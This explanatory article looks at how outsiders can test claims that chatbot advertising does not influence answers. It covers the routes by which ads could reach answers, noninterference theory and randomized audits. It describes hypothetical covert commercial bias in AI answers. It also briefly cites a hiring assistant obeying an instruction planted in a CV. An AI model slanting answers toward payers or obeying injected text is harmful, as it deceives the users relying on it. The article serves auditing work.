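# Testing claims that advertising, operator or monitoring objectives do not affect a model's answers

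## What companies claim, and how a second objective could reach the answers

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to some users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, in the United States. It promised that the ads would not affect the chatbot's replies. Such promises are common because companies that run AI models often have a second objective besides answering the user well. They sell ads, follow the instructions of an operator (a business that builds its own product on the model), or mark and monitor what the model writes. An independence claim is a company's statement that such an objective does not change the answers. If the objective does have a causal effect on the answers, by any route, the system has a leak.

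The provider, the company that trains or serves the model, can search its own code and records for leaks, but outside testers such as researchers, journalists, regulators and ordinary users cannot. What these testers should look for depends on exactly what the company has promised and where in the system a leak could arise.

### The promise and the business around it

On 16 January, before ChatGPT carried any ads, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, set out five principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). One of them, "answer independence", began with the sentence "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI repeated that sentence at the launch, in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), and added that every ad would be labelled "sponsored" and kept separate from the organic answer, which is the model's own reply. By 31 August, in *A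 milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the wording had become "Advertising does not influence the answers ChatGPT provides." The newer sentence may promise more, because "advertising" can mean the whole activity and not just the ads on the screen, but OpenAI drew no attention to the change. OpenAI gives the most detailed version on its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, where it says that it keeps the ad systems apart from the chat model and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" what ChatGPT writes.

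At launch, OpenAI showed the ads to logged-in adults on the Free tier and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the US. Its help page now also mentions ads for people who are not logged in. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans have no ads, and neither do the business and education plans. Free users can switch ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations about health, politics and other sensitive topics.

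At first OpenAI sold ChatGPT ads to a small group of advertisers, charged them by the number of times an ad appeared, and gave first place to the ad most relevant to the chat. In May, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced a self-service portal, payment per click, and tools that track whether someone who clicked went on to buy. Bids now count as well as relevance. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, describes a relevance-weighted second-price auction, in which the runner-up's bid sets what the winner pays. On 31 August OpenAI reported tens of thousands of advertisers and said that ad revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year less than 200 days after launch. By late October the programme covered 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

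Other companies make different promises. In the month of OpenAI's launch, Anthropic pledged in *Claude is a space to think* that its assistant Claude would stay free of ads, with no sponsored links beside the conversation and no product placements that the user did not ask for. It kept the option of revisiting the decision and said it would explain its reasons if it did. Microsoft (2026) makes a narrower statement in a transparency note for its assistant Copilot, saying that it receives no commission or other compensation for product suggestions or search results except where it indicates otherwise. That statement does not rule out ads, which Microsoft sells in Copilot. MediaPost's *Microsoft Launches Targeted Ads, Metrics, Diagnostics In Copilot AI Platform* described the company's early work on tailoring them to each user and moment.

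Google sells ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, and keeps them labelled and separate from organic results, according to Search Engine Land's *Google leaves door open to ads in Gemini*. However, *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (Google, 2026) announced a test of "Highlighted Answers", which are sponsored entries inside AI Mode's own list of recommendations. Each has a "Sponsored" label and what Google calls an independent explainer, written by its Gemini model. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reported that in October Google began extending AI Mode ads to ten more countries and, in the US, to follow-up questions. Perplexity, an AI search company, once tested sponsored follow-up questions that were labelled as ads but were written by the AI rather than the brand, according to The Keyword's *Google expands ad placements in AI Mode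 results*.

### The parts of a deployed chatbot

A chatbot is a chain of components. The central one is a language model, which turns input text into a reply using its weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and then stay fixed until the provider releases a new version. Most of the input comes from sources other than the user's latest message. The provider or operator puts a system prompt before that message, containing standing instructions that the user usually never sees. A memory component may add facts saved from earlier conversations, and a retrieval component may search the web and add passages from the pages it finds.

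Microsoft gives an unusually plain account of how Copilot handles a prompt. Classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, first screen the user's prompt, the conversation so far and the system message for harmful content. The system then determines whether the request needs web results and which of several language models should respond. That model writes the reply, and further classifiers filter it.

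ChatGPT's ad system runs alongside this chain. Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that it uses its own language model to interpret the conversation. The conversation is openly meant to influence the ad, so someone who asks for recipes may see an ad for meal kits. An answer and the ad below it will therefore often concern the same product even if the ad had no effect on the answer, so a screenshot of such a match is not evidence that it did.

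*Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) distinguishes static ads from generative ads, using *x* for the user's query, *z* for the information the system draws on, and *y* for the output. A static ad is a separate item that could appear beside any *y* without changing it. A generative ad arises when *z* contains sponsored material, so the answer is partly a product of the sponsorship. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT has only static ads.

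### Five routes to the answer

The most direct route is text in the prompt. In the design that Wu and Bao sketch, the system searches for ordinary information and sponsored material at the same time, and may then add the sponsored material to the model's input. If someone asks for the best running shoes under $100, a new shoe company could pay to have its product discussed among the established brands. An instruction telling a coding assistant to use commercial software instead of open-source alternatives would have the same effect as an ad. OpenAI says that by default ChatGPT cannot see the ads it shows. That rules out the ad's text as an influence, but not other commercially motivated instructions.

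A provider could also change which pages the retrieval component returns, without changing the prompt or the weights. Wu and Bao imagine scientific publishers who pay for an AI research assistant to favour their journals. The model might summarise and cite those papers accurately, and the bias would lie entirely in the papers it never received. Companies now sell or offer analysis of how web pages affect answers. Microsoft Advertising's *Win across all three eras of the web* announces tools to show brands which of their pages influence AI responses, and how much of each response comes from their content. A brand that rewrites its website to be quoted more often also changes the answers, but not through the provider's second objective. An outside tester who finds one brand oddly prominent therefore has to determine whether the provider changed the retrieval or the brand changed its pages.

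OpenAI documents one route from an ad to an answer, through memory and earlier turns of the conversation. According to OpenAI, hiding, viewing or clicking an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory. But a user can choose "Ask ChatGPT" in the ad's menu, which passes the ad to the model so that it can answer questions about it. If the user has allowed ChatGPT to refer to past chats, that conversation can then inform later ones. A user might ask about a meal-kit ad on Monday and get dinner advice on Friday that takes the kit into account. The user chose to ask about the ad, and many would welcome the result, but the ad has still affected a later answer. An ad can also affect answers without any special feature, when someone sees it, becomes curious and asks a question about meal kits that they wouldn't otherwise have asked.

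A second objective can also reach the answers through training, which works more slowly and leaves nothing in the prompt to find. Providers improve their models partly with human feedback on earlier replies. Wu and Bao warn that if some of those replies contained unmarked sponsored content, the commercial bias can persist in later models with no sponsor present. Removing the sponsored passages from the data creates another problem, because the users' reactions then refer to text that is no longer there, and the model may learn to make things up. These risks come from ads inside answers, but Anthropic argues that even ads in a separate box give a company reason to maximise how long people spend with the assistant and how often they return, while the most useful conversation may be a short one. In its example, a user mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore stress,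 habits and surroundings, while an ad-supported one would also consider whether the conversation offers a chance to sell something. A training signal based on conversation length could push a model in that direction without any mention of ads. OpenAI says that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

The last route is the choice of which model version to release. Suppose a provider has two candidate versions that score equally well on helpfulness, but in a trial the users of one version click on three per cent more ads, perhaps because its replies more often end with a list of things to buy. Managers choose that version. If they do the same at every release, the answers drift towards shopping, even though no training run ever had revenue as its target. OpenAI's principle that user trust and user experience come before revenue applies to such decisions, but outsiders cannot see how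 the company applies it when two versions are close.

A second objective could also affect answers in smaller ways at other steps in the system. An output filter could delete criticism of an advertiser, or the step that picks a model could send ad-supported users to a cheaper one.

### Three readings of the claim

"Ads do not influence the answers" can mean at least three things, and a company could keep one of these promises while breaking another.

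Read most narrowly, the claim that ads do not affect answers means that no advertiser can pay for favourable treatment in them. OpenAI makes this narrow claim on its help page, where it says advertisers cannot shape or rank responses. The claim rules out paid text in the prompt and paid places among the retrieved pages. It does not rule out training for engagement or choosing model versions by their revenue, because that pressure comes from the ad business as a whole rather than from any single advertiser.

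Another reading is that showing an ad does not change the answer beside it. The test compares answers to the same question with and without an ad. This is the most natural sense of the February sentence and the one outsiders can most easily test. It covers prompt text and retrieval choices that vary with the presence of an ad, but not bias in the weights or an advantage that a sponsor gets whether or not an ad appears. If Plus subscribers use the same weights as Free users, a commercially biased model would give both groups the same biased answers, and a comparison between them would show no difference.

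The broadest reading of the claim is that having an ad business does not change the model or the system around it at all. Any of the five routes would make that false. OpenAI comes close to this reading when it writes that responses are "driven by what's objectively useful, never by advertising".

| Route | No advertiser can buy favour | Showing an ad does not change the answer beside it | Having an ad business changes nothing |
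|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | Covered if an advertiser pays for the text | Covered if the text depends on the ad being shown | Covered |
| Choice of retrieved pages | Covered if an advertiser pays for the place | Covered if the choice depends on the ad being shown | Covered |
| Memory and earlier turns | Covered only if an advertiser can pay for an entry | Not covered: the effect falls on later answers | Covered |
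| Training on engagement or revenue | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Choice between model versions | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

On its broadest reading, the claim that ads do not affect ChatGPT's answers is false by OpenAI's own account. OpenAI says that ads help pay for its infrastructure and enable it to keep improving the intelligence and capabilities it offers. If so, the ad business changes the model by making it better. Few people would object to that effect, and the dispute is about changes that push answers towards what earns money. But nobody can observe the ChatGPT that OpenAI would have built if it had never sold ads, so no simple comparison can separate the harmless effect from the harmful one.

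All three readings are stricter than a standard that Wu and Bao propose for systems that put ads into their answers. They require that *U*(answer with ads) ≥ *α* · *U*(answer without ads), where *U* measures how useful an answer is and 0 < *α* ≤ 1. With *α* at 0.9, ads may reduce the answer's usefulness by up to a tenth. Even with *α* at 1, the answer may change if the new one is as useful. A system that replaced one hotel with an equally good one that pays would meet this standard but break a promise that ads have no influence. A test that only scores the quality of answers could therefore miss this influence.

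### Incentives, and the appeal to trust

Critics of OpenAI's promise mostly argue from incentives and do not claim to have caught the company breaking it. In *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, and that the company changed course after internal projections of a $14 billion loss. The Center expects advertisers to want more than a labelled box. It adds that users have no access to the training data or the fine-tuning (the later training that adjusts a model's behaviour), so they cannot check whether someone has adjusted the replies to favour a product. Anthropic makes a similar argument from history, that advertising incentives tend to expand once they become part of revenue targets and product planning, and that boundaries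 that were clear at the start blur. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and was promoting its own ad-free product, which is a reason to check its argument but does not refute it. Forrester, in *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, doubts both companies and expects Anthropic's pledge to be temporary too.

Events since February fit part of this prediction. OpenAI moved from relevance alone to auctions and from payment per view to payment per click. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported that the company also changed its ad rules four times between March and August and now admits some health and finance advertisers. In January, the head of Google's AI lab said there were no plans for ads in the Gemini app. By the spring, a Google executive was open to the idea, according to Android Authority's *Google Gemini could soon get ads* (2026). In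 December, Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, reported on a job listing that revealed plans for ads based on users' conversations. These changes all concern which ads run, where they run and how companies sell them, and none is evidence that an answer changed.

OpenAI argues that it would be against its own interest to let ads influence answers. It says people use ChatGPT for important and personal matters because they trust it, and that its long-term focus is on products people value enough to pay for, with ads as only one part of its income. In August it called protecting that trust its ["North Star"]. In March it said that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them.

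The reply is partly convincing, since a proven case of paid favour would be very expensive for a company with more than a billion weekly users. It is much less convincing for a bias that users are unlikely to notice, such as a slight preference for replies that lead to purchases. Trust falls when people discover a bias, and measures of trust record what users believe about the answers, which can stay the same while the answers change. The NYU centre wants regulators to require regular independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that align the model, and to ban paid influence over chatbot responses.

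## Noninterference: what the claim means exactly and what outside tests can prove

A promise that ads do not influence answers is a claim about where information flows inside a system. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gave an exact definition for such claims, called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with its commands affects what the second group can see. For example, if an officer who has access to secret files shares a computer with a clerk who does not, nothing the officer does should show up on the clerk's screen. According to SRI, where Goguen and Meseguer worked, the idea became a formal foundation for military systems that hold information at several levels of secrecy.

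### The definition, applied to a chatbot

Goguen and Meseguer model a system as a state machine. Each command can change the machine's state, and the state determines what each user sees. One group of users does not interfere with another if, for every possible history of commands, the second group sees the same thing when the first group's commands are deleted and the rest are run from the start.

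Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, use a version that suits chatbots better because it compares two input histories directly. Write *q*(*i*) for the outputs of system *q* on history *i*, and *L*(...) for the part of a history that belongs to the user's side. The system has noninterference if, for all histories *i* and *j*,

*L*(*i*) = *L*(*j*) implies *L*(*q*(*i*)) = *L*(*q*(*j*)).

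In words, if the user does the same things in both histories, the user's outputs are the same, whatever happens to the protected inputs.

In ChatGPT's case, the protected inputs are the advertisers' bids, budgets and campaigns. The user's side consists of the prompts and the organic answers. Although the ad appears on the same screen as the answer, it can count as a separate output that may depend on the bids, because Tschantz and colleagues allow an output channel to be as small as the ad container on a web page. The definition also allows information to flow from the conversation to the ad system, and bars only flow from the ad system to the answer.

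In a simple hypothetical example, two chatbots each accept only two prompts and always give the same reply in the same circumstances. A meal-kit company either runs a campaign or does not.

| Prompt | Campaign | Ad shown | Chatbot A's answer | Chatbot B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can I cook tonight? | Off | None | Tomato pasta | Tomato pasta |
| What can I cook tonight? | On | Meal kit | Tomato pasta | A meal kit |
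| How long do I boil an egg? | Off | None | Eight minutes | Eight minutes |
| How long do I boil an egg? | On | None | Eight minutes | Eight minutes |

Chatbot A has noninterference. Its ads depend on both the prompt and the campaign, which is allowed. Chatbot B lacks it because its dinner suggestion changes with the campaign, but someone who asked only about eggs would find nothing wrong. Establishing noninterference requires checking every pair of histories, since a single bad pair breaks it. In this example, that takes two comparisons. A real chatbot accepts any text, and its histories include earlier turns and saved memories, so nobody can check every pair.

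The definition settles some cases that everyday language leaves open. An ad that merely leads someone to ask about meal kits does not interfere with the answer, because the definition only compares histories with the same prompts. The "Ask ChatGPT" option in an ad's menu does violate the strict definition, because the user makes the same click whichever ad is there, but the reply depends on the ad. Security researchers handle such cases by listing the permitted information flows in advance, and *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for the security of AI agents, adapts this approach to language models. A precise version of OpenAI's promise would list the menu option as an exception.

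A tester must also decide which inputs to protect, and this choice determines which of the three readings of the promise is tested. Protecting the bids tests the narrow reading, that no advertiser can buy favour. Protecting the switch that turns ads on and off tests the reading that showing an ad does not change the answer beside it. For the broadest reading, the existence of the ad business would have to be an input, and the system would have to include training and the choice of model version. The narrower readings can miss the effects of training, because a deployed model's weights are part of the system and not an input to it. Suppose a provider trained a model last year to favour meal kits, and it now recommends them to everyone regardless of who is bidding. The model still has perfect noninterference with respect to today's bids.

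### Random answers and small leaks

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce two different answers without any leak. Comparing only the sets of possible answers allows for this randomness but can miss a leak. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but a version that always outputs the secret stays within the permitted behaviour and reveals the bit every time. Similarly, a chatbot might be able to recommend any of three hotels with or without a sponsor, yet pick the sponsor's hotel nine times out of ten when there is a sponsor.

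Tschantz and colleagues therefore use probabilistic noninterference, which requires every possible output to have the same probability in both histories. Suppose that without a campaign, a chatbot answers the dinner question with pasta 70% of the time, curry 20% and a meal kit 10%. If the percentages stay the same when the campaign starts, the property holds, even though an answer given with the campaign may differ from one given without it. If the percentages change to 65%, 20% and 15%, the property fails.

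Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, measures how badly noninterference fails. Here it is (0.05 + 0 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.05. Approximate noninterference allows a distance of at most some small number *ε* between the answer distributions for any two histories with the same user inputs. The probability that an answer has any given feature, such as the name of a certain brand, can then change by at most *ε*. A small *ε* can still affect many people. If *ε* is 0.001, the ads could change up to a million in every billion answers.

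*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that exact noninterference is too strong a goal for language models, because any token (a word or piece of a word) in the input may weakly affect any later one. This argument applies only to text that reaches the model, so an ad system that sends nothing to the model, directly or indirectly, can have exact noninterference. OpenAI describes such a design when it says that ads run on separate systems. Once sponsored text is in the prompt, an approximate guarantee is the most anyone can realistically expect.

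Štorek and colleagues measure leaks in bits, using mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another and is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent. If the meal-kit campaign is on half the time, an answer can reveal at most one bit about it, enough to settle whether it is on. A chatbot that recommended a meal kit exactly when the campaign was on would leak the whole bit. The shift from 10% to 15% leaks about 0.004 bits.

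The method in *GIF* makes small changes to the numerical representation of one stretch of the input and estimates how much the model's output probabilities change, instead of switching campaigns on and off. In one example, a hiring assistant reads a CV that contains an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the assistant complies. The estimated information flow into the recommendation is 82 bits from that instruction, 27 from the employer's own hiring criteria and 16 from the remaining text. Unlike a verdict of "leak" or "no leak", a measurement in bits can rank the influences on an answer. It does not show the direction of an influence, since praise and criticism of an advertiser could carry the same number of bits.

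The calculation normally requires access to the model's internals. Štorek and colleagues found that flows estimated on a small model carried over to models up to 200 times larger, so people without that access might be able to use the method. They would still need the full prompt, and outsiders cannot see the part of ChatGPT's prompt where a provider would put sponsored text.

### Why one conversation cannot show a leak

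Suppose ChatGPT recommends the same meal kit as the ad below its answer. Even a complete record of the conversation would not show whether the ad campaign affected the recommendation, because that depends on what ChatGPT would have answered without the campaign.

Clarkson and Schneider make this point in general terms. They call the record of one run of a system a trace. Some rules apply to each trace separately, such as a rule that a program may not write to the network after reading a file. An inspector can check the traces one by one and identify any that break the rule. But under noninterference, whether a trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system can produce. They call such a property of the whole set of traces a hyperproperty. Their everyday example is a limit on the mean response time over all runs. A single slow response does not break the limit by itself, because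 many quick ones may offset it.

In a deterministic system, two runs can refute noninterference if the user's inputs are the same but the protected inputs and the answers differ. An engineer with access to the program can search for such pairs by self-composition, which means joining the program to a copy of itself with renamed variables and checking whether the two can ever give the user different outputs for the same user inputs. If the system's answers vary randomly, the tester needs a large set of answers from each condition.

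Comparing runs also requires a way to restart the system from the same state. In one part of their theory, Clarkson and Schneider assume an observer who can reset the system at any time and begin a new run. A ChatGPT user can open a new chat or a new account, but cannot return the servers, the advertisers' bids and the web to the state they were in a minute earlier.

### What an outsider can prove

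Tschantz and colleagues studied what someone in this position can do. They examined how Google used information about people's browsing to choose ads, so they looked for a flow in the opposite direction, from the user to the ad, but the mathematics is the same. Their analyst has no access to the program, cannot see or set its internal state, and has only limited knowledge of its surroundings. The analyst can choose some of the inputs and observe some of the outputs.

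Their first theorem concerns black-box tests, which use only inputs and outputs. It states that any such test that ever reports interference is unsound, meaning that it will sometimes report interference where there is none. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a test reports interference after a certain sequence of inputs and outputs.
2. Build a second system that replays exactly those outputs in the same order, whatever anyone types.
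3. The second system ignores all its inputs, so it has noninterference.
4. The test sees the same inputs and outputs in both cases, so it reports interference again, and this time it is wrong.

In principle, then, a thousand conversations in which the brand appears only while its campaign is running could all come from a fixed script.

The second theorem is that any black-box test that ever certifies noninterference is unsound, provided that the system has at least two possible protected inputs and two possible outputs to the user. The proof uses a second system that behaves exactly like the certified one on the inputs the tester tried, but gives a different output after a protected input the tester did not try. The test wrongly certifies this second system too.

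Both theorems rule out certainty, but the first matters much less in practice. Suppose a tester tosses a coin before each of 20 conversations to decide whether a campaign is on, and the brand appears in every answer with the campaign on and in none with it off. A fixed script could produce this result only if its brand mentions happened to match all 20 coin tosses, and the chance of that is about one in a million. Randomisation does not help in the same way against the second theorem, because it provides no evidence about situations outside the test. A realistic system could behave like the one in the second proof, even if its provider never tried to deceive the tester. For example, a provider that sold influence only over hotel recommendations would pass any test about recipes.

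The third theorem is why experiments are the right substitute for proof. A system has probabilistic interference if and only if, for some fixed sequence of user inputs, the protected inputs can have a causal effect on the user's outputs. Tschantz and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition of an effect. A factor *X* has an effect on *Y*, with *Z* fixed, if there are two values of *X* for which setting *X* to one rather than the other changes the probability distribution of *Y*.

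The proof translates the state machine into a causal model. Every input, state and output at every moment becomes a variable, and the machine's rules become the equations that connect them. The proof then shows that setting the input variables in the causal model gives the same output probabilities as feeding those inputs to the machine. The two definitions are therefore equivalent. Interference means that two histories with the same user inputs give different output distributions, and an effect means that two settings of the protected inputs give different output distributions while the user inputs stay fixed.

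If the experiment is sound, a standard statistical test of whether two variables are independent can therefore test for noninterference. The paper compares the task to a drug trial with mice. No mouse can both receive the drug and go without it, just as no one can run the same moment of Google's system twice. But with many mice assigned at random, the ones that would have died anyway are very unlikely to all end up in one group.

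In one experiment, they randomly chose five of ten browsers to visit car websites, then collected the Google ads that all ten saw on a newspaper's site. They repeated this 20 times. Each time, they compared how many ads with car-related words the two groups saw, using a permutation test, which measures how often a random regrouping of the browsers would give a difference at least as large. The difference was statistically significant in 18 of the 20 repetitions. When none of the browsers visited car websites, it was significant in one of 20, about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

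Such an experiment can establish a flow without showing who is responsible for it, because separating direct from indirect effects takes further work. Google might pass information to an advertiser, who then changes a bid, which changes the ad. In that case the flow exists in the combined system of Google and its advertisers, but not necessarily within Google. Similarly, if an advertiser rewrites its website the week its campaign starts, the new pages can change a chatbot's answers without any action by OpenAI.

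A test that finds no interference gives an upper bound on how common it is likely to be, but doesn't prove there is none. Suppose a chatbot's answers are not random. A tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from real use, asks each with the ads on and off, and gets identical answers every time. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the ads change the answers to fewer than about one in 1,000 such prompts. This bound applies only to the kind of prompts sampled, and to the ad campaigns and the system as they were during the test. Tschantz and colleagues write that proving noninterference by observation would require looking at every possible measure of the outputs under every possible sequence of inputs. The alternative is to prove it within a theory of how the system works, but an outsider usually knows too little about the system to do this.

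### How many answers a comparison needs

Even for a single prompt, a tester needs enough answers to tell two probability distributions apart. The number depends on *k*, the number of different outcomes that the tester distinguishes, and on *ε*, the smallest difference worth finding. Chan, Valiant and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that the best possible test needs a number of samples proportional to the larger of

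*k*^(2/3) / *ε*^(4/3) and *k*^(1/2) / *ε*².

They measure *ε* as twice the total variation distance, which changes only the constant in front. Learning both distributions in full and then comparing them would take about *k*/*ε*² samples. The table shows the formula's value for *ε* = 0.05. Because the formula leaves out a constant, the numbers are meaningful only relative to one another.

| What the tester records | Outcomes (*k*) | Value of the formula |
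|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer names the brand | 2 | 570 |
| Which of ten brands comes first | 10 | 1,300 |
| Which of 1,000 products it recommends | 1,000 | 13,000 |
| Which of a million web pages it cites first | 1,000,000 | 540,000 |
| The whole text, if it has 100 words with two options for each | about 10^30 | about 6 × 10^21 |

The last row assumes only two options for each word. A model usually has far more, and the number of answers required is already impractical. Chan and colleagues' test shows why so many are needed. It counts how often each outcome occurs in the two sets of samples, say *X* times in one and *Y* times in the other, and adds up ((*X* − *Y*)² − *X* − *Y*) / (*X* + *Y*) over all outcomes. An outcome that occurs only once in total contributes (1 − 1)/1, which is zero. Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so if each whole text counts as a separate outcome,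 the total is zero however different the two sets are. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) reports that with far fewer than *k*^(2/3) samples, no test can reliably tell apart certain pairs of distributions, even when their total variation distance is one half.

These results are for the worst case, in which the tester has no idea where the difference might be. A tester who suspects favouritism towards a brand can reduce each answer to a coarse measure, such as whether it names the brand, how many competitors it lists or whether it links to a shop. The first row of the table then applies instead of the last.

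If a coarse measure, such as how often the brand's name appears, changes when the campaign is on, the distribution of whole texts must change too. But the name may appear equally often even though the model has stopped mentioning the product's faults. As with the theorems, a test based on one coarse measure can therefore provide strong evidence of a leak much more easily than strong evidence that there is none.

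Lowering the risk of error requires relatively few additional samples. Under the formula in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020), cutting the probability of a wrong verdict from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies the number of samples by at most about 2.3, while halving the smallest detectable difference can multiply it by four.

The tests described so far distinguish a difference of exactly zero from one of at least *ε*, and they give no guarantee when the difference is real but negligible. Approximate noninterference calls for a test that accepts differences of at most *ε*₁ and still catches those of at least *ε*₂, which takes more samples. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studies this more realistic problem. If *ε*₁ is half of *ε*₂, the required number of samples grows with *k*/log *k*, nearly in proportion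 to the number of outcomes, *k*, whereas for the earlier tests it grows with *k*^(2/3). At a million outcomes, *k*^(2/3) is 10,000 and *k*/log *k* is about 72,000. At a trillion, they are 100 million and 36 billion. With two or ten outcomes the increase is modest, which is another reason to keep the measure coarse.

### Commercial influence as a treatment effect

Noninterference is about any change in the answers, whoever gains from it. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define something narrower. For them, commercial influence is a shift in a model's outputs that serves an identifiable commercial interest, compared with what the model would have produced without any intervention. For a product *x*, a user with preferences *u*, a context *c* and an intervention *π*, the influence is

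*P*(*x* | do(*π*), *u*, *c*) − *P*(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*).

The first term is the probability that the model recommends *x*, or that the user selects it, with the intervention. The second is the same probability without it. In the dinner example, the campaign raises the meal kit's probability from 10% to 15%, so the influence is five percentage points. Unlike total variation distance or bits, this measure shows whether the intervention made *x* more or less likely. It can also be zero for a given product while other parts of the answer change.

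The definition covers paid advertising, a platform's preference for its own products, and manipulation by third parties without the platform's consent. Qiu and Mei point out that these can look alike in the output but need different remedies, respectively disclosure, antitrust enforcement and better security. They also sort influence into four tiers by what the intervention changes first.

| Tier | What changes first | Example | What detection takes |
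|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Product advertising | The product that the answer names | A brand in a recommendation | Looking for product names |
| 2. Content framing | The category or story that the answer stresses | Supplement makers pay for answers about tiredness to stress vitamin deficiency | Comparison with an answer free of the influence |
| 3. Behavioural redirection | The next step that the user or agent takes | An AI agent searches one travel site and not its rival | Tracing a later action back to the suggestion |
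| 4. Preference shaping | What the user wants | Repeated favour for certain brands over many conversations | Following users over a long period |

In the second tier, the probability of a product is a sum over the possible framings *X*:

*P*(*x* | *u*, *c*) = Σ *P*(*x* | *X*, *u*, *c*) · *P*(*X* | *u*, *c*).

Suppose 20% of answers about tiredness discuss supplements and half of those name a certain pill, so the pill appears in 10% of all these answers. If a sponsor raises the share that discuss supplements to 40%, the pill appears in 20%, even though the model chooses among supplements as before. A coarse measure based on brand names could detect this increase, but it would miss the change in framing if the answers recommended supplements in general and the user then bought the best-known brand. The formulas for the third and fourth tiers have the same form, with the user's next situation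 or changed preferences in place of *X*.

The definition's weak point is its second term, the probability without any intervention, because it is hard to observe. Users see only the answer they get. An auditor may be able to turn the ads off, but that doesn't remove any bias already trained into the weights. If training on revenue had raised a product's probability from 10% to 15%, the auditor would find 15% with the ads on or off, and would measure an influence of zero instead of five points.

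It's also unclear what a neutral answer would be. Models have leanings that no one paid for, and their answers vary with chance and with the wording of the prompt. Commercial framing changes what an answer emphasizes and omits, as these other influences do. Qiu and Mei treat a robust neutral baseline as an open problem, and they do not prove under what conditions the effect could be recovered from data. For the fourth tier, the baseline would also have to include the user as they would have been without months of influenced conversations.

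A test of noninterference can avoid part of this problem because it can compare any two settings of the protected inputs and does not need a neutral answer. If a tester could swap the bids of two rival hotels and the recommendations followed the bids, that would show a leak even if nobody knew which hotel an unbiased model would have chosen.

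## How to run a counterfactual test from outside

A tester outside OpenAI can choose which of their own ChatGPT accounts show ads, though they cannot swap the bids of two rival hotels. Since May 2026, a tester with a small budget can also buy ads in ChatGPT and check whether paying changes the answers. Both methods are real experiments because the tester can randomize the choice.

### Switching ads off at random

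Users on the Free tier can opt out of ads in their settings. OpenAI says that opting out does not change how ChatGPT answers. A tester can check this by opening a batch of Free accounts and tossing a coin for each one to decide whether it opts out. Turning off ad personalisation is not enough, because it changes which ads appear but does not remove them.

The opt-out has to be assigned at random because people who choose it may differ from people who don't. They may ask different questions, and ChatGPT's memory of those chats could affect later answers. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, randomised an opt-out to study Google. Their tool, AdFisher, ran simulated users in fresh browsers and opted half of them out. From about 18,000 ads, they found that opting out changed which ads Google showed.

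Opting out of ads in ChatGPT also lowers the message limit and removes some tools, so a difference between the arms could come from these restrictions. The tester can reduce this risk by keeping both arms under their message limits and asking nothing that needs the missing tools. Temporary Chats carry no ads on any account, so if the arms also differ there, the restrictions are a more likely cause than the ads. If the arms don't differ in ordinary chats, neither the ads nor the restrictions had a visible effect, unless their effects cancelled out.

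The tester has to compare all the answers in one arm with all the answers in the other, including answers that had no ad below them. Comparing answers with and without ads within the ad-supported accounts can mislead, because OpenAI can use the model's replies when choosing an ad. A reply that happens to mention meal kits may cause a meal-kit ad to appear.

Keeping all the answers requires a larger experiment. Suppose ads appear below 30% of answers and raise mentions of a brand by two percentage points in those answers. The average rise across all answers is 0.6 points, and detecting it takes about 11 times as many answers as detecting a two-point rise.

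### Buying the ads

Until May, an advertiser had to spend at least $50,000 to try ChatGPT ads, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). OpenAI's *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads* now gives a minimum daily budget of $25 in the US. Advertisers can set start and end dates, and can target ads by country and often by state, city or postal code. OpenAI's *Ads Manager Availability* lists 52 countries where businesses can sign up without a sales team, although some new accounts can at first advertise only in their home country.

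Suppose researchers work with a small shop that sells 12 similar products. Each week they advertise six of them, chosen at random, and ask ChatGPT a fixed set of shopping questions that do not mention the shop. If the organic answers name a product more often in the weeks when it is advertised, the advertising has affected the answers. At the minimum budget, a ten-week test costs about $10,500.

A week is a convenient unit because OpenAI's budgets run from Sunday to Saturday and delivery within the week can be uneven. A campaign may spend up to twice its daily budget in one day, use up its weekly allowance early and stop until the next week. OpenAI's *Frequently asked questions* adds that delivery can fluctuate while the system is in beta, and that ads must pass review before they run. The researchers should therefore record how many views each ad received to confirm that the campaign ran.

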